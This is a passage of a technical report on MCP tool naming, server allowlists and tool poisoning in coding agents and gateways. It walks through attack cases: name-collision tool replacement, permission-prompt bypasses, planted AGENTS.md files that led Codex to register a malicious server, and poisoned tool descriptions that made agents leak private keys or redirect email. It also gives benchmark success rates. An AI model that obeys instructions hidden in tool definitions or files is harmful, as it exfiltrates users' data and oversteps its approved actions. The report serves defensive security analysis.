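Cursor limited the combined length of server and tool names to 60 characters. Its staff suggested renaming `google_workspace` to `gws`, which would shorten the longest combination from about 66 characters to 53. But in any host that matches rules by server name, existing rules stop applying to a server when it is renamed. This leads to extra prompts if the lost rule allowed a tool, and can leave a gap in policy coverage if it denied one.

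### When two tools have the same name

Adding the server's name to the tool's name distinguishes two `search` tools, as long as their servers have different names. In Gemini CLI, if two servers have the same configured name and offer tools with the same name, the tool that registers last replaces the earlier one. A rule written for the earlier tool then applies to its replacement.

MITRE's *WeKnora* (2026), an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes an attack that uses this kind of replacement. WeKnora is Tencent's framework for analysing and searching documents with language models. It named tools in the form `mcp_{service}_{tool}`, which is ambiguous in the same way as Gemini CLI's format. The client had no effective check for names already in use, so a malicious server could register a tool with the same qualified name as a legitimate tool and replace it.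 The attacker could then obtain the system prompt and the conversation, and might be able to run other tools with the user's privileges.

The entry, CVE-2026-30856, classifies the flaw as the use of an incorrectly resolved name. Its severity score is 5.9 out of 10. The attack is complex and requires some existing privileges and an action by the user, but it can expose a lot of confidential information. A proof of concept existed when the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the entry in March 2026. Tencent fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0.

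Saved approvals also need unambiguous names. When a Gemini CLI user chooses "always allow this tool", the program adds the tool to an internal list, whose entries Google describes as having the form `serverName.toolName`. If the program stores each entry as a single string, dots can cause the same confusion as underscores. The tool `tools.list` on the server `admin` and the tool `list` on the server `admin.tools` would both become `admin.tools.list`.

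Other flaws arise when a host identifies a tool from information the caller can influence. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could skip its prompt for a dangerous tool when different parts of a request identified the tool differently (GitLab, *OpenClaw's Conflicting Tool Identity Hints Bypass Dangerous-Tool Prompting*, 2026). Versions before 2026.2.23 also automatically approved some calls based on untrusted metadata and what the tool's name looked like (GitLab, *OpenClaw ACP client has permission auto-approval bypass via untrusted tool metadata*, 2026).

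Model Context Protocol also warns hosts against relying on the name a server reports for itself, because several servers may report the same one. Gemini CLI instead uses the name in its own configuration for qualified names and for its list of permitted servers. However, a configured name does not prove which program is running.

### Rules that never take effect

Some rules fail because they use a name that the host does not recognise. For example, Claude Code displays the `TaskStop` tool as "Stop Task". Rules match only the actual name, so a rule for `Stop Task` never applies. Claude Code warns about this at startup for deny and ask rules.

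Claude Code warns about any deny or ask rule whose tool name matches no tool it knows, which helps users find typos. But it does not check names that contain an underscore or an asterisk, and every qualified MCP tool name begins with `mcp__`. Claude Code therefore gives no warning if a user misspells `mcp__tickets__delete` in a deny rule. Checking these names at startup might produce false alarms for servers that have not connected yet, but Claude Code could repeat the check whenever a server's tool list arrives.

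Syntax can also disable a rule. Claude Code lets users restrict an MCP tool by the value of one of its arguments, but only through a command-line option. If the same rule is in a settings file, Claude Code skips it because it contains parentheses. An interactive session lists the skipped rule in a dialog about invalid settings, and a separate diagnostic command also shows it. A scripted run doesn't show the dialog, so a team could run an agent unattended for some time with a deny rule that has no effect.

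A fault in Cursor stopped it from reading a user's rules at all. In July 2026, a user of version 3.9.16 reported it on the company's forum under the title *`permissions.json` MCP wildcard allowlist entries are not honoured, while exact entries execute*. The user had allowed `honeycomb:get_*`, but Cursor still asked for approval to run `get_workspace_context` on that server. Tools listed by exact name ran without a prompt, so the user concluded that wildcard matching had broken.

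Cursor's staff instead attributed the fault to a recent change, which made Cursor skip a user's personal list whenever there was no team or administrator list to take precedence over it. Cursor was therefore reading neither the wildcards nor the exact names. They thought the exact names had seemed to work because the user had approved those tools earlier in the session. The user doubted this because the test had used a new conversation, but had also found 23 stored approvals that might explain it. The user later confirmed that version 3.10.17 fixed the fault.

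Because the list contained only permissions, ignoring it caused more prompts but gave the agent no extra access. Ignoring a list of denials could have let forbidden calls through. Cursor's log made the cause harder to find because it recorded the tools as "not in allowlist" when the program had not consulted the list. A log that distinguished an unmatched tool from an unread list would have shown the user the actual problem.

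### The Mcp-Name header

A gateway between hosts and servers may not receive the qualified name. The `Mcp-Name` HTTP header repeats the tool name in the request, which is the name defined on the server, so it doesn't include the server's name. The Model Context Protocol release announcement gives the example `Mcp-Name: search`.

A gateway rule that allows `Mcp-Name: search` therefore has the same weakness as a Gemini CLI pattern that matches one tool name on every server. To tell two `search` tools apart, the gateway must also identify the server, for example by the address the client sent the request to. An administrator cannot simply copy `mcp__docs__search` from Claude Code's settings into the gateway's rules.

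Gateways that combine several servers into one can cause the opposite problem. The host may show a single server called `gateway`, with tools such as `docs_search` and `web_search`. Claude Code would then name the document tool `mcp__gateway__docs_search`, which an earlier rule for `mcp__docs__*` no longer matches. Docker's `mcp-exec`, described earlier, would also hide the name of the tool it calls from a gateway that reads only the header.

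Authorising calls by header also requires the header and the body to agree. Otherwise, a caller could show the gateway one request and the server another, according to *StandardHeaderValidator* in the documentation for Model Context Protocol's PHP software kit. Servers that predate the 2026-07-28 revision may not check for a mismatch, so the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers advises gateways that enforce policy on them to check the protocol version. A gateway should reject a request if the version is missing or too old to require servers to compare the header with the body.

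The same proposal forbids gateways and servers from trusting header values when making security-sensitive decisions. That warning mainly concerns arguments that clients copy into headers, such as a customer's identifier, but the tool's name also comes from the caller. The warning is in some tension with the announcement's suggestion that gateways authorise calls directly from headers. To be cautious, a gateway could use the header to refuse a call early, but grant access only after separately identifying the server and checking the user's permissions.

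A gateway that reads the message body can still interpret it differently from the server. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes such a flaw in Envoy AI Gateway, which did not correctly follow the rules on upper and lower case in JSON-RPC, the message format that the protocol uses. This mismatch could let a call get past the gateway's controls.

### Conditions for an unambiguous scheme

For rules to identify tools reliably, a naming scheme has to meet several conditions:

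- **Separate parts:** The host stores the server's identifier and the tool's name in separate fields and compares each with the matching field in the rule. If a model's interface requires one joined string, the host looks that string up in its registry and does not try to split it.
- **Unique server identifiers:** The host assigns the identifiers and refuses to give two servers the same one. An identifier stays the same whether the server comes from a plugin or a user's configuration, or else the rule's author can see and cover every form.
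- **No clashes after changes:** Replacing characters or shortening names never makes two tools identical. A host could add a short hash, a code calculated from the full original name, to make a clash very unlikely. If one still occurs, the host rejects the new tool and leaves the existing one in place.
- **Agreement between components:** The host, any gateway and the server all understand a message as naming the same tool on the same server.
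- **Visible failures:** The host reports rules that it has skipped and rules that match no tool, and repeats the check when a server connects or changes its list. Scripted runs write these reports to a log or stop, since no one is there to see a dialog.

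## How a policy establishes which server is running

The first part of a qualified tool name is a label that someone chose when they registered the server. A host can split the name correctly and still apply a rule to the wrong program, because the label does not determine which program runs. To approve a particular server, a policy needs other evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
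|---|---|---|
| Label | Someone gave the server this name in a configuration | Which program it is |
| Endpoint (a remote server's web address) | Where the host sends its requests | What software answers them |
| Launch command (for a local server) | Which program the host starts, and with which arguments | What the program's files contain |
| Package name | Which entry in a public code library, such as npm for JavaScript, the code comes from | Which version runs, and who wrote it |
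| Publisher | Which person or company released the server | Whether the server is safe |

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both let administrators match servers by address, command or label, but not by publisher. An address is the closest substitute, since the owner of a domain normally controls which server runs there. A package name is weaker evidence, partly because other people can publish packages under similar names. Even a known publisher's server may not be safe. Anthropic reviews connectors before it lists them in its directory, but it does not audit any MCP server for security.

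### A rule that approves a label

Suppose an administrator wants developers to use GitHub's official server and allows the label `github`. A developer follows an online tutorial and registers an unofficial program under that label. The policy allows the program because the label matches. The rules for tools also rely on the label, so if the organisation also allows `mcp__github__get_*`, Claude Code runs the unofficial program's `get_` tools without asking.

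Anthropic warns administrators that a user can give any server the label `github`, so an allowlist or denylist entry that matches a label is not a security control. Once a Claude Code allowlist contains an address, every remote server must match a listed address, and once it contains a command, every local server must match a listed command. A matching label is still enough to allow a remote server if the allowlist has no addresses, or a local server if it has no commands.

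The table shows the effect on three servers that all bear the label `github`:

| The allowlist contains | Remote server at the approved address | Remote server at another address | Unapproved local program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| The label and the address | Loads | Blocked | Loads |
| The label, the address and one approved command | Loads | Blocked | Blocked |

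If an administrator adds only the address, any local program called `github` still loads, even though the administrator might assume that the label no longer matters. Deleting the label entry would also stop such programs from loading.

Claude Code compares commands exactly, including the order of the arguments. This works well in an allowlist, but in a denylist one extra argument avoids a match. The comparison also ignores environment variables, some of which change the code that a program loads when it starts. An administrator can control these by defining the whole server in a central file. A denylist can also match addresses, but a denial for `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only the standard port, so a server on port 8443 of the same host still loads.

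Users can also extend the list, because Claude Code by default merges the allowlists from every settings file, including the user's own. An administrator has to turn on a separate setting to make the central list the only one that applies.

### GitHub Copilot's two allowlists

GitHub gives companies two ways to restrict the servers that Copilot can use. In the older one, a company hosts a registry, a catalogue of approved servers, and sets Copilot to "Registry only". According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, this setting compares only the server's name or ID, and users can bypass it by editing configuration files. It has the same weakness as the `github` label, since the entry behind an approved ID can change while the ID stays the same.

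According to GitHub's earlier *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, Copilot compares both the name and the address of a remote server, but only the name of a local one. The current documentation does not make this distinction, so an administrator should not count on the address check. The registry method is still a preview, and GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* lists it as not prioritised for development.

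GitHub now recommends a managed settings file, which administrators keep centrally and users cannot override. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced the feature in August. The allowlist matches remote servers by address and local servers by exact command and arguments. It also accepts labels, but only as a convenience. Copilot standardizes addresses before comparing them, so a different spelling of the same address does not escape a rule. Copilot blocks any server whose configuration it cannot read or verify.

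VS Code also checks commands and addresses again after it fills in any variables, as Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains. Without the second check, an entry could match the rule as written and then start something else. VS Code blocks any server that is missing from the managed allowlist, even if it appears in the registry.

The managed allowlist protects only sessions in programs that enforce it, which in August 2026 were the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code. VS Code can also run Claude or Codex instead of Copilot's own agent, but neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Microsoft disables both by default wherever those settings apply. An administrator can allow them again, but their sessions then run without the managed controls on MCP servers.

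### Amp approves a package and not a version

Amp, another coding agent, can also check servers against a company's registry. But for local servers, according to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, it matches the package's name and the type of registry the package comes from. A developer can request the latest version, a fixed version or a range of versions, and all of them count as the approved package.

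If an administrator examines and approves version 1.2 of a package, the approval therefore extends to version 1.3 before anyone has examined it. The administrator doesn't have to approve every update, but tools added in version 1.3 arrive on an approved server. Pinning the version would require a separate control.

Amp does more to ensure that the named package is the one that runs. Developers usually start these servers with a runner, a program such as `npx` that downloads and runs a package in one step. A runner's options can make it add other packages, use a different registry or run a local file. Amp blocks the options it recognizes as having these effects. It also blocks servers whose environment variables would change what the runner executes, a check that Claude Code's command matching lacks.

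This part of the check blocks only the runner options on a list, and Amp allows all others for compatibility. If a runner gains a new option that changes what it executes, Amp will presumably accept it until someone adds it to the list.

The machine that starts a server checks it against the registry. Amp's website checks the remote servers that users add in settings, while the developer's own machine checks local ones. A machine that cannot reach the registry blocks every server it would otherwise start. An administrator can also apply the registry only to particular users, in which case everyone else can use any server.

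### Docker's checks at registration and at use

Docker applies policy twice, once when a developer registers a server and again when an agent uses it through the MCP gateway. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, a rule for one point does not automatically apply at the other. Administrators write the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Docker denies any governed action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

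At registration, a rule can use both the developer's chosen label and the server's identity, which for a remote server is its address. When a tool is used, Docker associates it with the registered label, so a rule for a specific server has to rely on that label.

Suppose a company starts with a rule that permits all MCP activity. One developer registers `https://mcp.example.com/mcp` as `example`, and another registers the same address as `helper`. The company then decides to withdraw the server. The administrator's first step is to forbid any registration of that address, but this affects only future registrations. Docker keeps the saved ones, and developers can still load them. The next steps would go as follows:

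| Rules in force | New registration of the address | Calls through `example` | Calls through `helper` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything permitted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban on registering the address | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, with a ban on using `example` | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| The same, with a ban on using `helper` as well | Refused | Refused | Refused |

If an administrator stops after the first ban, the rule is correct and matches the right address, but both agents continue to use the server. Stopping after the second ban still misses a label that a colleague happened to choose. Docker's example uses three rules for each label, covering tool calls, reading the server's data, and retrieving its prepared prompts. Two labels therefore need six rules, in addition to the ban on registration.

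Even then, the registrations remain visible, and an agent may still see tools it cannot call. A built-in gateway tool that starts the server's login process needs its own rule, because Docker does not treat it as one of the server's tools. The same applies to `mcp-add`, which lets an agent add a server by itself.

Claude Code avoids part of this problem by checking addresses and commands before it loads a server, and again when a user reconnects one. A new ban on an address therefore blocks any saved server at that address the next time it would load, whatever the server's label.

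### Matching the label and the address together

Docker's remedy is to permit registration only when the label and the address are both the expected ones. The following rule adapts its example to a server called `tickets`:

```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"register", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"tickets" &&
  resource.identityURL == "https://tickets.example.com/mcp"
};
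```

Unless a broader permission is in place, a developer cannot register another address as `tickets` or register the approved address under another label. The label then identifies one address, so rules that apply when the server is used can rely on it. This also makes the server simpler to withdraw, because once the administrator removes the rules that permit its use, the default blocks every call.

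The arrangement depends on the rest of the policy and on what developers registered earlier. Any rule that permits an action is enough to allow it, so a leftover rule that permits all registrations would make the joint match pointless. Registrations made before the rule also remain in place. If someone had already registered a different address as `tickets`, later rules for `tickets` would apply to that server, so an administrator who introduces the joint match has to examine existing registrations first. Docker also does not evaluate these policies for users without active enforcement.

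Local servers are harder to identify. When a developer registers a server by giving a command, Docker's *MCP policy reference* defines the server's identity as the path of the program that the command starts. Two unrelated packages that both run through `npx` would have the same identity. A rule can also examine the command's arguments, but Docker treats them as an unordered set.

Developers can also register a local server from its entry in a registry. Docker then builds the identity from the server's name, not the entry's address, so matching the name as well probably adds little. Command details may also be missing for these servers, and a rule that forbids a particular command does not match when they are. Docker suggests a rule on server type for administrators who want to block every local server regardless of its command.

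### Servers that start when a user trusts a folder

All of these checks are most useful when nobody made a deliberate decision to add the server. A developer who downloads a software project may also receive a shared file that registers servers. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) examined what happens next in four command-line agents. Adversa, a security company, found that all four could start a project's servers as soon as the user accepted a prompt to trust the folder. It compared what the prompts disclosed:

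| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI gave the most information, but it listed the servers by name, and whoever wrote the project chose those names. A user who sees `github` in the list can't tell from the name which program it refers to.

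Adversa found that a project's own settings could approve its servers in advance, bypassing Claude Code's usual request for approval, so the user did not decide on each server separately. An older version of the prompt warned that the project's file could run code, and it let users trust the folder with MCP turned off. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general question about whether the user trusts the project.

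Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users cannot give informed consent when the prompt does not mention the servers. This objection is strong, because a local server runs with all of the user's privileges and can read files outside the folder. Anthropic's position does help teams, whose members can share a working configuration without approving each part of it.

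Adversa proposed that hosts ignore such approvals when they come from project files, and that they ask about each server in a separate prompt that defaults to no. Scripted runs show no prompt, so they would need a different safeguard. Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code in GitHub's automated workflows turned on a project's servers automatically, so a proposed code change could introduce a new server. Adversa advises companies not to run the agent this way on unreviewed changes.

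An administrator's allowlist helps even if the prompt does not. Claude Code checks a project's servers against the list as it does any others, so an allowlist of exact commands blocks an unlisted server even after the user has trusted the folder.

### A server registered through a planted instruction file

An agent can also register a server because of something it has read. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an `AGENTS.md` file on a customer's computer. Developers use `AGENTS.md` files to give coding agents standing instructions for a project, but this one was in the Downloads folder and contained instructions to install a malicious package. Nobody knew how it got there. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran.

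The company's researchers then gave the same file to Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own configuration (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). That configuration applies to the whole machine, so every later Codex session would load the server, whatever the project (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*).

Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a folder it trusts, and that it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. But a website can save a file to that folder at any time, so the user may have trusted the folder before the file existed. As far as the published accounts show, the missing check was a person's approval of the new server itself.

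Forever Security reports that Codex ran the planted code in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. The company also estimates that about half of its customers run an agent in their Downloads folder. David could not verify that estimate, and one security company's customers may not be typical.

The researchers also tested their own file on Claude Code, this time trying to change settings rather than register a server. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, but Markovic reports that the attempt succeeded about half the time.

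Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That fairly describes how agents treat such files, but it does not explain why permission to read instructions should include permission to register servers. A host could require a person to confirm every new server, whichever folder the session started in. The host could also check each server's exact command against an administrator's list whenever it loads one, provided the agent cannot edit the list.

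## Tool descriptions that carry hidden instructions

A policy can identify a server correctly and still allow harm through the text the server supplies. Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model inside a tool definition. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Invariant Labs, a developer of security software for agents, published on 1 April 2025.

Invariant gave Cursor a tool for adding two numbers, with extra instructions in its description. Nothing checked the description before the model read it. When a user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file and a private login key, then sent their contents to the tool's server in one of the tool's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments.

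### Threats that resemble tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is a kind of prompt injection in which the instructions are hidden in a tool's definition. The more familiar kind puts them in a tool's result, which reaches the model only after the tool is called. A definition can reach the model before the user has asked for anything. A filter that inspects only results misses poisoned definitions.

How well a model resists injections in tool results is weak evidence of how well it resists injections in tool descriptions, and vice versa. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) put texts written for tool results into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The paper suggests that a tool result has more influence because it is the latest text in the context.

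Malicious code is a separate problem. A weather server with accurate tool definitions could copy a password file while returning a correct forecast. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with tampered servers and some with other attacks. They compared the agent's messages and tool definitions with a log of the requests that the tools' processes made to the operating system. Each source of evidence revealed attacks that the other largely missed, so a harmless definition is not evidence that the tool's code is safe.

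A description can also promote a tool without containing any instruction that a reviewer could object to. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) wrote descriptions that led models to choose an attacker's tool over a legitimate one with the same function. GPT-5 chose the attacker's tool in up to 92% of tests. Choosing the tool does no harm by itself, but it gives any malicious code behind the tool a chance to run.

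Researchers use "tool poisoning" in different ways. Dai and colleagues reserve the term for tools that look harmless but do damage when they run, which is the malicious code described above. Two success rates for "tool poisoning" may therefore measure different things.

### How an uncalled tool can redirect an approved one

Most hosts put the tool definitions from all connected servers into a single context. The model cannot reliably confine a sentence in one tool's description to that tool, so the sentence can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant calls this shadowing.

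Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool description in Cursor, using a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to address all email to the attacker. The agent followed it even when the user had named a different recipient, and did not need to call the adding tool for the attack to work.

The same thing can happen under a policy with a rule for every tool. Suppose an administrator allows the `send` tool on a server called `mail` and sets `convert`, on an outside server called `units`, to ask. The description of `convert` contains an instruction to redirect email. A user then asks the agent to send a contract to a client:

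| Event | Rule that applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The host lists both servers' tools | None, because listing is not a call | Both descriptions enter the context |
| The model requests `send` with the attacker's address | Allow | The contract goes to the attacker |
| The model never requests `convert` | The ask rule has nothing to match | The user sees no prompt |

Coverage is 100% throughout. The administrator considered both tools and was right to be cautious about `convert`, but the ask rule for `convert` controls only calls to that tool. A rule restricting the recipient could have stopped the message, but its author would have needed to know which addresses to permit.

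Denying `convert` outright would have worked in hosts such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which withhold a tool's definition from the model when a rule denies the tool completely. Default deny therefore has an advantage over default ask that is unrelated to approval fatigue, provided the host applies the default before it builds the context. A host that shows the model every definition and refuses only the calls would leave the `send` tool exposed.

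Claude Code loads only tool names until the model searches for a definition. This probably helps too, because an unrelated tool's description may never enter the context. But an attacker can presumably write a description that matches common searches, and the names still come from the server.

### Microsoft's invoice example

In June 2026, Microsoft published guidance that uses a finance team's Copilot Studio agent as its example. The agent can read the company's supplier records, send email through Outlook and call an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approved that server, but nobody did a separate security review.

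The server's developer then changes the tool's description, and the agent receives the new version without another approval. When an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent follows the new description. It collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary in its call to the outside server, which gives the attacker the summary. The analyst still gets a plausible answer. The next section covers how hosts handle changes to tool descriptions.

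The analyst has permission to read the invoices, and the company has approved the outside server, so each call is legitimate on its own. Unlike in Invariant's email experiment, the agent calls the poisoned tool, so a check on that call's arguments might detect the leak.

Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it does not name any affected organisation. The invoice case is an illustration, not a reported incident.

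Microsoft's recommendations would help to different degrees. Turning off "Allow all" would not stop this attack, because the team already uses the altered tool. Microsoft also advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and to review every change to them. That would work if the reviewer noticed the added text. A data loss prevention rule, which inspects outgoing arguments for sensitive material, could block the summary even if nobody noticed the text, but it would still have to let through the bank details that the tool legitimately needs.

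### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox, the first large test of tool poisoning, from 45 real servers with 353 tools. In each of 1,348 cases, they added a poisoned tool to a server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the calls it produced. They counted an attack as successful if the model requested a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. They counted a request for the poisoned tool as a failed attack, since the aim was to misuse tools that the user already trusted.

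Attacks that hid instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. The success rate was highest against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models rarely recognised the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused in less than 3% of cases. Most of the attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hidden instruction.

Attacks that changed an argument of a call the user wanted succeeded 46.7% of the time, more often than attacks that caused an unrelated call. The email example is an attack of the first kind, which a rule that matches only tool names cannot detect.

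More capable models were often easier to attack in earlier tests, but some of the most capable models tested in 2026 had the lowest attack success rates. In the earlier tests, turning on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. The researchers attribute such differences to better instruction-following.

### Seven clients in November 2025

The host's design might also matter. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven host applications against four attacks, which tried to read sensitive files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a remote script. They judged 16 of the 28 results safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. All four attacks succeeded on Cursor, and the other unsafe result was the script attack on Cline, an agent for VS Code.

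Five of the seven agents did not check tool definitions before registering tools, and Cline and Gemini CLI did some checking but not systematically. Much of the protection came from the model, especially Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to read the files or download the script. In the link attack, two command-line agents counted as safe because a terminal could not display the disguised link.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their design cannot establish this because the clients ran different models. Cursor used its default selection of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used an older Claude model than most of the others. Cursor's poor results could be partly due to its models. All of these clients have probably changed since the test.

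### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models in July 2026

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the software by running the same models in twelve configurations. Eleven used frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and the twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. With 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, this gave 9,720 combinations.

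Each agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. The researchers planted a fake secret in the agent's files and set up a web server that recorded any contact. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a call carrying out the hidden instruction or if the recording server received a request. By this measure 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate differed greatly between models:

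| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The totals differ because the researchers left out attempts that ended in an error or that a framework could not run. For Claude Fable 5, these included attempts that the provider's content filter blocked before the model answered.

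Frameworks made much less difference on average. Nine of the twelve configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and a code inspection found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any of them. Individual models varied more. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine.

The other three differed for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios where the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because the component that runs its calls rarely completed outgoing calls. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

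### What an attack success rate measures

A success rate is the share of valid attempts in which the model did what the researchers counted as success. For a deployed agent, the chance of harm during a task is roughly

P(a poisoned definition is in the context) × P(the model follows it) × P(the host lets the calls run)

Experiments mainly estimate the middle term. Researchers supply the poisoned definition themselves and usually test agents without the permission rules that a careful organisation would have, so a rate of 22.9% does not mean that attackers compromise 22.9% of agents.

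The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Of the 2,113 successes that Shaikh and Montaruli counted, the recording server received a request in 742 and the secret itself in 255, or about 8% and 3% of all scored attempts. These lower figures understate the danger because many of the other successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools. In the experiment, those tools only logged the call and sent nothing on, but a real attacker could have kept whatever the arguments contained.

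A model that resists the attacks in one test may still be vulnerable to others. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in the 2026 test. The provider may have served a different version of the model, but the tests also differed in their scenarios, surrounding software and definition of success.

Attacks also tend to succeed less often on models they weren't developed for. *A2M* (2026) describes a method that adapts tool definitions and results to a particular model. The attacks succeeded on average 74.4% of the time on GLM-4.6, the model used to develop them, and 24.5% of the time on four other models without further adjustment. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would probably succeed less than 74.4% of the time, but one who can test against the same model might succeed much more often than the attacks in a fixed benchmark.

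Low rates can still add up, because a poisoned definition may be present in every session. If each task carried an independent 1.5% risk, the chance of at least one success in 100 tasks would be

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The risks are probably not independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome, which suggests that a description that fails once will usually fail again. The true figure for one fixed description should therefore be well below 78%. An attacker who can keep changing the wording has a better chance of success.

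### Showing definitions to the user

Invariant recommends that hosts show users the full tool description and mark the parts that the model will read. Otherwise, users who approve a server do not know what text they are letting into the model's context. Showing the full description also lets a technically minded colleague review the tool definitions before anyone uses them.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) demonstrated that the text an approver sees can differ from the text the model receives. A host should therefore ensure that its approval screen represents all the text it sends to the model, and reject any tool definition it cannot display faithfully.

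Even visible text may not arouse suspicion. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions of a tool from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Those with conspicuous commands had average ranks of 2.57 and 2.68. The study's own promotional descriptions averaged 4.00, and the harmless ones averaged 4.03. People can apparently notice crude instructions when asked to look for them, but users who approve tools while doing other work are unlikely to look as closely.

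Showing the user each call's arguments also helps. In the email example, the user never sees a prompt for `convert`, but a prompt for `send` would reveal the wrong address. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline displayed all arguments but required the user to scroll sideways to read long ones. Wrapping long values onto new lines, or listing the recipient first, would make the wrong address easier to notice. Showing arguments would not help when a rule already allows `send`, because the user would see no prompt.

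### Scanning definitions for instructions

Scanners can check tool definitions before they reach the model. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of defences for the protocol, reports that MCP-Scan inspects a host's configuration and tool definitions before anything runs. Cisco's scanner combines fixed rules with an analysis of the text's meaning. Microsoft recommends its own product, Prompt Shields, for finding commands in text that should only describe a tool.

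Shaikh and Montaruli tested how well simple rules work by writing a scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Every correct detection came from the check for instruction-like wording. Most false alarms were descriptions that directed the model to a more suitable tool on the same server. The scanner missed attacks that placed the instruction outside the description or used wording the rules didn't cover.

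At these rates, administrators would have to review many false warnings if poisoned tools are rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000 tools, five of them poisoned, and the scanner performs as it did in the test. It would flag about two of the five and about 72 harmless tools, so only about 3% of its warnings would be real. An administrator might then dismiss warnings out of habit, as a user with too many prompts might.

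Scanners that use a language model can recognise a wider range of wording, but they also raise false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) attributes the false alarms from Cisco's scanner to a model that judges tools by their descriptions instead of their code, and so labels legitimately powerful tools unsafe. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on examples detected malicious descriptions well. It found no single feature that marked a description as malicious, and concluded that the whole context matters. This finding is a reason to prefer trained classifiers to lists of forbidden words, although good results on familiar examples do not show how well a classifier handles an attacker who adapts.

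Dai and colleagues tested adaptation more directly by running several kinds of misleading description through five detectors. The table gives the share that each detector flagged for three of them:

| Detector | Conspicuous tag | Explicit command to choose the tool | Text optimised to read naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scanner | 100% | 2.12% | 0% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MCP-Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
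| GAPMA-D | 4.25% | 8.51% | 4.25% |
| A general language-model detector | 90.1% | 85.3% | 0% |

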